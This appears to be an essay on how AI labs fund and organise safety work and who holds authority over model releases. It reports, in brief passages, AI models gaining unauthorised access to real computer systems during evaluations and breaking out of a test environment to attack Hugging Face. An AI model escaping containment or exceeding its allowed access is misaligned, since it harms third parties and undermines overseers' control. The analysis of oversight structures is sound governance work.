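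All three can fail if the chief executive decides to abandon them. Money held outside the company is safer in that respect. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept a stake of about 26% in the business and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", meaning technical protections against the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the sum between the two. Companies can also pool money. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund started with a little over $10 million, including gifts from philanthropists, which is roughly what Anthropic spent on compute every five hours in the first half of 2026.

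Outside money, even when there is plenty of it, may still depend on the lab's success. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares partly so that a Public Benefit Fund can hold stock without voting. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion when it listed on 19 November 2026 and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. A fund with 1% of the shares would have lost about $7 billion on paper, and its trustees would have had a financial reason to want the next model released on time.

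The other weakness of outside funding is that researchers who receive it still need a lab's permission to experiment on its unreleased models. A grant lets them rent processors and study open models. Outside funding therefore suits research whose results apply to many models, and criticism that a lab would not pay for, but it cannot replace the staff who work on a particular model before release.

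### Public goals in place of a quota

Anthropic protects safety work mainly by setting public goals for results rather than by promising resources. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The policy describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says the company will openly grade its progress. If the company misses a goal, it has to discuss the miss in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

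The Roadmap describes the idea as a "forcing function" (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the work needs people from several departments who do not report to the same manager, and it can conflict with the company's short-term commercial interests. If everyone has seen the date, a security engineer who needs help from a product team has a better argument for getting it. All full-time employees see the unredacted version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

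The table combines the current Roadmap with the grades in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026):

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how customer-data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, as of 8 July |
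| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly met |
| Find more weaknesses in safeguards than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
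| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |
| Publish two further policy proposals | 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 | Open |

The grade for the goal about outside testers is the most convincing because that goal came with a clear test. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same job and compared the system's results with theirs on 8 questions for each of 3 generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other, within 24 to 48 hours each time.

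The goal for Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its model should behave, went less well. The company kept the document up to date and assessed its models against it, but tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than planned. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Dropping a useless check is sensible, and a fixed quota would not have prompted anyone to notice the problem. But Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date without replacing it. That left alignment as the only one of the Roadmap's four areas (the others are security, safeguards and policy) with no dated goal of its own, although the goal on recording development work covers part of it.

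Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this pattern. Goals with a clear finish are easier to set, pursue and grade, and alignment has fewer of them. A compute quota would not have this bias, because it funds research even when no one can say in advance what the research should produce.

Anthropic also sets the goals and grades its own progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that such public goals commit the company to very little. He is right that Anthropic can change them whenever it likes, and it promises only to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal because it has failed to reach it. Still, outsiders can see each original target and Anthropic's reason for every change, which they could not do with the quarterly budgets of OpenAI's Superalignment team. A lab could publish both a roadmap like Anthropic's, which shows what safety staff produced, and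 a quota, which would show what resources they had.

### Moving 150 engineers

The Roadmap also records that on 5 May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its extreme-security project by four and a half months so that the people involved could work on more ordinary security improvements. By then, the company was already moving far more staff into security work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed on 31 August that the company had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort began in early April, as Fortune (2026) also reports, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's new Mythos model was an attractive target for well-funded attackers, and the company was running more AI agents internally than its older monitoring could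 handle. Some researchers switched from training new models to working on security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

If the engineers stayed for three months on average, the transfer supplied about 37 person-years of work. No lab could have hired that many qualified people so quickly. The exit criteria are also useful, because a fixed return date would have tempted managers to wait it out.

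Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. In July, it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such evaluations. A large temporary workforce can fix known problems, but it is less likely than people who study the risks all year to find problems that nobody has identified.

The transfer also gives little evidence about whether a lab can expand alignment research in the same way. Product engineers already know how to restrict access to a server, and their own division benefits when they do it, but most of them could not design a test for deception after a week of preparation.

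A second transfer is closer to that case. In November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

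These staff have more relevant skills than product engineers, and their absence slows the work that creates new risks. The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a delay was likely to be unpopular with investors. It is too early to know what the staff will achieve or how many will stay in safety work once training begins.

### How much to tie the leaders' hands

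The case for flexibility is that nobody knows in January what a lab will need in June. Anthropic's leaders could respond in April because no rule reserved those engineers for product work. A guaranteed allocation can also be a mistake, like the one that left the lab 15 worse off in the four-block example.

The case for commitment is strongest for long projects. Suppose an experiment needs processors for four quarters, and each quarter there is a 25% chance that the lab's leaders will take them away. The researchers then have only a 32% chance of finishing. If the risk is 5% a quarter, the chance rises to 81%. Researchers with a 32% chance of finishing will sensibly choose a shorter project, and the leaders may never learn what the longer one would have found.

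These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Both of Anthropic's transfers moved staff towards safety work, and when it postponed the extreme-security project, staff moved from one kind of security work to another. A rule that restricts only cuts to the total safety allocation would have allowed all three changes. The OpenAI team needed protection against moves away from safety work. A lab can therefore set a minimum allocation for safety and leave its leaders free to add to it or change how safety staff use it.

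The notice period limits the loss from a bad guarantee. If the 15 in the four-block example is a yearly loss and the leadership can withdraw the block after one quarter, the loss is only about 4. A cash crisis could justify a faster cut, but the chief executive should then have to tell the board that there is a crisis.

One risk of a minimum is that leaders who have met it may feel they have done enough. A lab that promised 6% might never consider whether it needed 15%. Leaders should therefore reconsider the figure at fixed intervals, perhaps before training each new generation of models, and safety staff should argue for a larger share then rather than in the middle of a launch.

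## Choosing where safety staff report

A minimum allocation determines how much compute a safety team gets, but not who chooses its projects, decides its promotions or passes its findings to the leadership. The manager the team reports to usually does all three. If that manager also has to release a model by June, the team may receive its full 6% of compute and spend most of it on work that helps the launch.

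### Embedded, separate or both

A lab can embed its safety staff in research and product teams, so that an engineer who trains the model to refuse dangerous requests reports to the person in charge of the chat application. It can instead put them in a separate unit whose head reports to the chief executive or the board. Or it can do both, with embedded staff doing most of the daily work and a smaller separate unit checking it.

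One argument for embedding safety staff is that they can weigh in months before release, when researchers make many of the choices that affect safety, such as which data to train on and which behaviour to reward. A reviewer who first sees the model three weeks before launch can ask for a filter or a delay, but it is usually too late to ask for different training. Embedded staff also hear which test an engineer skipped and which odd result the team decided to ignore, and they can examine an unreleased version of the model without asking another department for access.

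Separating safety staff can also set them against their colleagues. When OpenAI folded its Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation in 2024, several safety experts told The Information that the team's separation might always have been a problem, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. The Information also wrote that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure, since it seemed to put more power directly under chief executive Sam Altman.

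The case for separation is mainly about incentives. An embedded researcher knows that a manager with a launch date writes her performance review, so she may describe a problem a little more mildly, even if no one orders her to drop it. She may also have grown attached to a model she spent a year helping to build. If the schedule slips, her manager can move her to launch work, whereas a head of safety with a separate budget could refuse such a move. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for putting hard-to-measure work into separate jobs also supports separation.

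A separate safety unit still has to report to someone. A chief executive can settle disputes quickly, but also answers to investors for revenue and may have little time for safety. OpenAI employees said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, is not closely involved in security, and that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make many of the daily decisions (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*). Board members face less pressure to launch products, but they work part-time and know much less about the models.

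Suppose embedded safety staff would notice 80% of serious problems and clearly report 60% of those to the leadership. A separate unit would notice 50%, because it knows less about the model, but would clearly report 95% of those. The leadership would then receive clear reports of about 48% of serious problems under either arrangement.

| Arrangement | Serious problems that reach the leadership |
|---|---|
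| Embedded staff only | 48% |
| Separate unit only | 48% |
| Both, and the separate unit runs its own tests | 73% |
| Both, but the separate unit sees only what embedded staff report | 46% |

With these invented numbers, neither arrangement beats the other. Having both helps a great deal if the separate unit has its own model access and compute. The 73% also depends on the two groups missing different problems, so the real gain would probably be smaller. If the unit only reviews what embedded staff send it, the lab has added another place where a warning can get lost.

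The best arrangement also depends on the job. Staff who build security and most misuse protections can reasonably report to a product division, which wants that work done anyway. The case for this is weaker for staff who test for dangerous capabilities, because a product manager badly wants the tests to come out a certain way. Alignment research is harder to place because it requires close contact with the people who train models, but its benefits may come long after their next deadline.

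A lab can have alignment researchers sit with the training team every day while the head of safety sets their pay, assesses their work and controls their budget. This arrangement loses some efficiency, since a researcher may get conflicting requests from two managers. It also works only if the training team keeps sharing information with researchers it cannot reward or punish.

### The three lines model

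Companies in other industries often organise this mixture with the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published its current version in 2020. The model divides risk work by role:

- First-line staff run the activity and are responsible for its risks. In a lab, these are the researchers who train the model and the staff who turn it into products.
- Second-line staff are specialists who set standards, advise the first line, monitor what it does and challenge it.
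- Third-line staff are internal auditors, who check the work of the others and report to the board.

A lab's safety function includes both first-line and second-line staff. An engineer who trains the model to refuse harmful requests is first-line, because her work is part of building the model. A team that tests whether the finished model could help someone make a biological weapon is second-line. Problems arise when the same team builds a safeguard and judges whether it is good enough. The lab can avoid this by giving the two tasks to teams with different managers, even if both teams belong to the safety function.

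The model is useful because it makes the people who create a risk responsible for it. If a lab's only safety arrangement is a large separate unit, its researchers may conclude that safety is somebody else's job. But second-line staff need the first line's goodwill to give useful advice, and they may lose it when they object to a release.

Banks adopted an earlier version called the "three lines of defence", with poor results in some cases. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk officers lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the money. The 2020 version allows companies to blend first-line and second-line roles, which suits small firms but makes that blurring easier. One can therefore learn little about a lab from a chart showing three lines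 without also knowing who pays the second-line staff and how senior they are.

### NASA's safety office before and after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

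The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, held that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It paid particular attention to the safety staff. On paper, NASA already had a separate safety office. It had created the office after a presidential commission on the 1986 explosion of the shuttle Challenger recommended one whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

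But that office mostly wrote policy and gave advice. The safety staff who dealt with the shuttle worked at NASA's field centres and depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding. They had too little capacity to do detailed analysis of their own. The investigators thought this meant that in meetings they had to either accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who nearly always had more information.

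NASA's arrangement had the main weaknesses of both embedding and separation. Its safety staff relied on the programme for money, yet they knew less than the programme's engineers. This put them close to the last row of the table in the calculation above.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This mattered because managers had gradually come to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue after it caused no disaster on earlier flights. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The investigators also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct control over the shuttle's safety staff, with its own resources.

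NASA followed much of this advice. In 2003, it set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, whose engineers carry out independent tests and analysis for programmes across the agency, which gave critics of a programme somewhere to get evidence. Over the next two years, NASA built a technical authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions about particular systems to named specialists. By 2007, it had replaced this with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, and much of the daily work had passed to the field centres. The people who hold this authority work closely with a programme, but the programme does not fund them.

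The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Before a launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally opposed flying because they were still worried about foam. Their objections at least reached the person who made the decision, the administrator Michael Griffin, but he was free to reject them and launched anyway. The crew returned safely.

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%, so the record is weak evidence of any improvement. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, which may have mattered more than the reporting lines. In 2005, seven members of the panel that assessed NASA's preparations to fly again complained that the agency's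 managers still lacked rigour.

After the Challenger accident, NASA had its head of safety report directly to the head of the agency, but 17 years later the safety staff below still depended on the programme they were checking. A lab could repeat this mistake by appointing a chief safety officer who reports to the chief executive while the research division pays for the testers and their compute.

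### Evidence from bank risk officers

Banks provide better statistics than space agencies because there are many of them and they publish accounts. Traders and executives can earn large bonuses by taking risks that pay a little in most years and lose a great deal in a bad one. Risk officers are supposed to stop this. Safety staff in an AI lab are in a similar position, because their colleagues gain from an early release that probably does no harm.

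Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American banking groups that held 78% of the assets of the country's banking system at the end of 2007. They read the groups' public filings from 1994 to 2009 and built an index of how strong and independent risk management was. It combines six facts:

- whether the group has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
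- whether that person is among the five best-paid executives
- how the person's pay, without shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average

Chief risk officers were often less powerful than their title suggests. There was one in about 81% of the yearly observations, but only 40% had executive rank and about 21% were among the five best paid.

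Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with tail risk, which they define as a group's average loss in share value on its worst 5% of trading days. The table shows the differences that went with an index one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between a group and the average:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Tail risk in the crisis years 2007 and 2008 | 10.6% lower |
| Return on assets in 2007 and 2008 | 89% higher |
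| Tail risk from 1995 to 2010, comparing different groups | 5.4% lower |
| Tail risk from 1995 to 2010, comparing each group with itself over time | 13.2% lower |

The percentages are relative to the average. A group lost 4.7% on an average bad day, so the last row means a loss of about 4.1% instead, a modest but worthwhile improvement. The 89% is probably so large because banks earned so little in those two years, and Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of the crisis effects.

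The main difficulty is establishing causation, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer need not have changed anything. Comparing each group with itself over time removes lasting differences in character, but a group might also become more cautious and do both at once. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked at how much other groups of similar size strengthened their risk management after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. They used this to predict the strength of each group's own risk management in later years, since its competitors' decisions should not reflect its own appetite for risk. The results were in the same direction. This does not fully solve the problem, because groups of similar size may have other things in common, such as the attention of regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter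 in practice and are very hard to separate.

They also found that the groups with the worst losses in 1998 did not strengthen risk management more than the others afterwards, so a bad experience does not seem to make a company fix its reporting lines. Higher scores on the index were linked to better share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years, which gives executives little reason to strengthen risk management in advance.

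The index does not record whom the risk officer reports to. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the reporting lines and other governance features of 372 American banks in 2006 with the banks' results from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity than other banks. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most other features, such as having a risk officer on the executive board, made no clear difference.

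This is the most direct evidence for having safety staff report to the board rather than the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues suggest that the chief executive and the risk officer may have conflicting interests, since growth in good years can bring large losses in a crisis. But the study covers a single crisis, and cautious banks may have been more likely to choose a direct line to the board. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a risk officer on the executive board. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that the same structure could have lowered returns in a boom.

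Other research found that appointing a risk officer can increase risk. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and then bought far more new and untested derivatives. The study covered 157 large banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

The study offers two explanations. Many risk officers set out to maximise returns for a given level of risk instead of keeping risk low. As Pernell told the American Sociological Association, they saw the bank's margin for error as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to bring risk up to the permitted limit. Other managers may also have relaxed because somebody else was now in charge of risk.

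These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Pernell and her colleagues studied what happened after banks appointed a risk officer, while most of Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures how much status the officer and the board's committee had. The outcomes also differ, and a bank can hold many derivatives without having the worst losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found no clear link between a group's index before the crisis and its derivatives trading during it.

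The bank studies suggest that a lab gains little from a safety chief without power, and that power is not enough if the chief has the wrong goal. A chief who takes pride in getting every launch approved on time may push risk up to the limit of the lab's policy, as some bank risk officers did. However, the studies measure only losses to shareholders, so a structure that protects a bank's owners might still let a lab put other people at too much risk.

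### The separation rule in the EU code

The European Union has included part of this thinking in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which helps developers of general-purpose models show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. In Commitment 8, which applies to the most capable models, signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing severe risks, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

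Measure 8.1 sets out how to define the responsibilities. Companies can divide them in the way that suits their own structure, but the measure also describes an arrangement that counts as full compliance. It has four parts:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks belongs to the executives who run the activities that create them, such as the heads of research and product.
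- Support and monitoring, including risk assessment, belongs to at least one executive who is not also responsible for those activities.
- Assurance belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside checks where appropriate.

This is essentially the three lines model with the board added. The monitoring condition is the strictest part because it rules out putting one executive in charge of both building models and judging their risks.

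Under the rule, a lab could embed nearly all of its safety researchers rather than place them in a separate unit. The rule also creates a presumption, so a company that meets all four conditions does not have to prove anything further about this measure. A company that fails one of them can still try to show that its responsibilities are clear in some other way. The condition does not specify whom the monitoring executive reports to, although the study by Aebi and colleagues suggests that this matters.

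OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined to sign it.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has changed where its safety staff report more often than any other large lab is known to have done. The table gives the main changes:

| Date | Change | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment team closed | Researchers joined the wider research organisation |
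| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team closed after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned | Staff moved to other teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment team closed | Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Safety and research placed under one vice-president | Safety teams kept their own head, one level down |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness team disbanded, according to a report that OpenAI disputes | Specialists in existing teams took charge of separate risks |

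The Superalignment team, whose compute OpenAI kept well below 20%, did technical research, while AGI Readiness advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for far more capable systems. Gizmodo describes Mission Alignment as an apparent successor to Superalignment, but OpenAI had set it up mainly to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. Closing it therefore probably removed less technical capacity than closing a true successor would have. Still, each time OpenAI closed a team, it moved the work into other parts of the company and never created a new, more independent unit.

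The July reorganisation mattered most for the reporting line. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relied on Wired's reporting, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese as vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes her role as newly created. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent head.

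OpenAI gave the usual reasons for embedding safety staff. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". In a memo to staff, he added that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases.

Chen's argument is a good reason for safety staff to work alongside researchers, but a much weaker reason for the two groups to share a boss. If a lab releases a model every few weeks, a separate safety team that begins its review near the end will either hold up every launch or do a superficial job. But faster releases also increase the pressure on anyone who supervises both research and safety.

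According to aidatumpoint's newsletter commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, that boss may herself report to Chen. If so, the safety teams are two levels below the executive responsible for research. Chen also helps decide who gets compute. In Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), Brockman says he delegates decisions about research compute to "Mark or Jakob", apparently Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

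A safety team could benefit from this arrangement because Chen would have some responsibility for both its results and model development. The managers who turned down the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute were not responsible for that team's results. But when a safety experiment and a training run need the same processors, an executive whose main job is to produce better models would choose between them, and there would be no independent head of safety to take the dispute to the chief executive.

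It is unclear how the July structure fits Measure 8.1, because OpenAI may have assigned the monitoring role to any of several people. If Glaese holds it, her title suggests she is also responsible for research, which would not satisfy the condition. But Gizmodo also describes her as head of alignment. If the research she supervises is mainly about alignment and safety, and other executives run the development of new models, she may be separate enough to satisfy it.

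If the role belongs to Jain, she seems to be responsible only for safety, but she is a level below Glaese, and the condition requires a member of the company's executive management. OpenAI could also have chosen someone outside research, such as a senior legal or compliance officer. The reorganisation probably makes the presumption harder to rely on, but this is not in itself a breach, since OpenAI can meet the measure in other ways.

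### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design protections. It moved the team's first head to other research in 2024, and his successor stepped down in 2025 to work on healthcare as a self-described intern. The company hired a new head in early 2026.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI gave responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. OpenAI disbanded the team weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other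 developers.

OpenAI denied the report the next day, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Jain, "our head of safety".

Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Having one person above them is an advantage because some dangers involve more than one kind of risk. A model that is only moderately useful for biology may become more dangerous if it is also good at breaking into laboratories' computers. Somebody has to combine the separate assessments, and according to OpenAI that person is Jain. The statement did not mention the head of Preparedness, although Engadget had reported in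 July that the company still had one.

Frequent departures weaken any of these structures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four senior people who had recently left: Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Agarwal had also chaired the internal group that OpenAI put in charge of safety governance in 2025. A new head of safety needs time to learn which warnings to press and which executives will listen, and the people best able to teach them this had left.

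The July reorganisation is not to blame for the attack on Hugging Face. Frenkel and colleagues report that two employees had warned top executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that nobody added further security measures. The earlier structure, in which the safety head's title did not include research, did not prevent this.

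The warnings also reached top executives, so a better reporting route would not have been enough. The company lacked an executive who could act on them without having a release date to protect. Security had much the same problem. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Brockman was taking over product. Employees also said he was one of two people who made many of the daily decisions about security. One person may handle both jobs well, but nobody else at his level is there to argue for a delay when they conflict.

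### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has put research and risk under the same executive. In October 2024, it named Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, held the post while serving as chief technology officer. An officer with research duties would have trouble meeting the separation condition in Measure 8.1, though Anthropic could name someone else to meet it.

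This choice has advantages because a cofounder who understands how the company trains its models is hard to mislead or ignore. OpenAI's Superalignment team had roughly this in Ilya Sutskever, and its compute apparently became scarcer after he lost his influence. Anthropic's arrangement also depends on who holds the post. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a check from outside management through the directors it elects.

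For much the same reason that Chen gave, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved Google's Responsible AI teams from its general research division to Google DeepMind in April 2024. The move was meant to put them nearer to the people building and scaling the models. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior staff from different parts of the lab, which reviews important projects. This comes closer to combining embedded staff with a separate check, although the council's members work for the lab whose projects they review.

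Alphabet's divisional structure gives safety staff at Google DeepMind some extra protection, because the heads of Search and Cloud, the divisions that earn most of the revenue, don't supervise the lab or pay directly for its shared research. That separation weakened in October 2024, when Pichai moved the Gemini app team into the lab. Since then, the lab's leaders have been responsible for a major consumer product as well as for research and safety.

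Meta went furthest towards embedding. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said this would help the team's work reach more of its products. In 2025, NPR reported that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for changes to its apps. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, while human reviewers would concentrate on new or complicated cases. These reviews mainly concern privacy and harm on social networks, so they are only a rough guide to how Meta handles its most capable models. But a questionnaire has the same weakness as the separate unit in the last row of the earlier table, because reviewers learn only what the product team tells them.

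## Giving safety staff authority over releases

A good reporting line gets warnings to decision-makers, but a lab also needs a rule about who can stop it from training a model further, using it internally or selling it. The people named in that rule need enough time and information to use their authority.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

In a 1997 paper, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority usually belongs to whoever has the information.

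In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike to anyone who has not studied them. Some are disastrous, so nobody wants to pick one blindly. The boss finds out which project suits her best with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out which suits him best with probability *e*. Both probabilities rise with effort. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability

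(1 − *E*) × *e*

If a busy boss has a 20% chance of knowing enough to choose (*E* = 0.2) and her subordinate has a 90% chance (*e* = 0.9), she makes the choice 20% of the time and he makes it 72% of the time, though she has formal authority throughout. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

The subordinate's effort makes a difference only when the boss is uninformed, so he works less if she checks more. Similarly, safety staff whose chief executive routinely ignores their findings have less reason to investigate thoroughly.

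A safety reviewer with a veto can be like the busy boss. If she has three days and a summary written by the launch team, that team has most of the real authority. Her position is worse than the boss's in one respect, because an AI model with a launch date is released unless somebody objects, whereas in the theoretical model nothing happens when nobody knows enough. A release gate, which stops work until the AI model passes a safety review, makes stopping the default again.

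Suppose 10 of a lab's next 100 releases have a serious problem that a proper investigation would always find. A reviewer with a veto has time to investigate 30 releases, chosen at random, and approves the rest, so she stops three of the bad ones on average. An adviser without a veto investigates all 100, and the chief executive follows his advice 80% of the time, so the lab stops eight on average.

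### Who decides at three labs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises on releases. Staff write one report on what a model can do and, if it needs safeguards, another on how well they work. The group reviews these reports and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

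The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the safety group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

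The advisory group's real authority therefore depends on how much leadership trusts it. Members who want another term may also save their objections for the worst cases. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough to pass. A vague standard leaves more to the final decision-maker's judgement.

OpenAI has since added to these rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, rules out deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It refers readers to the 2025 document for details of who decides. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting that document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes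 a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is weaker than a requirement, though it may only be loose wording.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans can go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The officer also approves relevant decisions about particular models, and so has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group. The policy has no tie-breaker for disagreements between the two executives, so the officer appears to have a veto.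 However, the officer has also had research duties.

The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors, such as the argument that its model adds little to the danger because rivals already sell something similar. This gives people outside management a veto. But the executives who approve the report have a large say in its argument, and they can avoid the extra approvals by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms.

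OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument and requires no extra approval. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, and that safety experts were divided over the new policy.

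The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the lab releases a model that has reached a listed level of dangerous capability. On paper, this gives the body more authority than OpenAI's advisory group has, but the framework doesn't make clear whether a chief executive can overrule it.

The value of giving safety staff authority over releases also depends on what counts as a release. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and published its safety documentation several weeks later. The company said it had tested the model and the documentation could wait because the release was "experimental".

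| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
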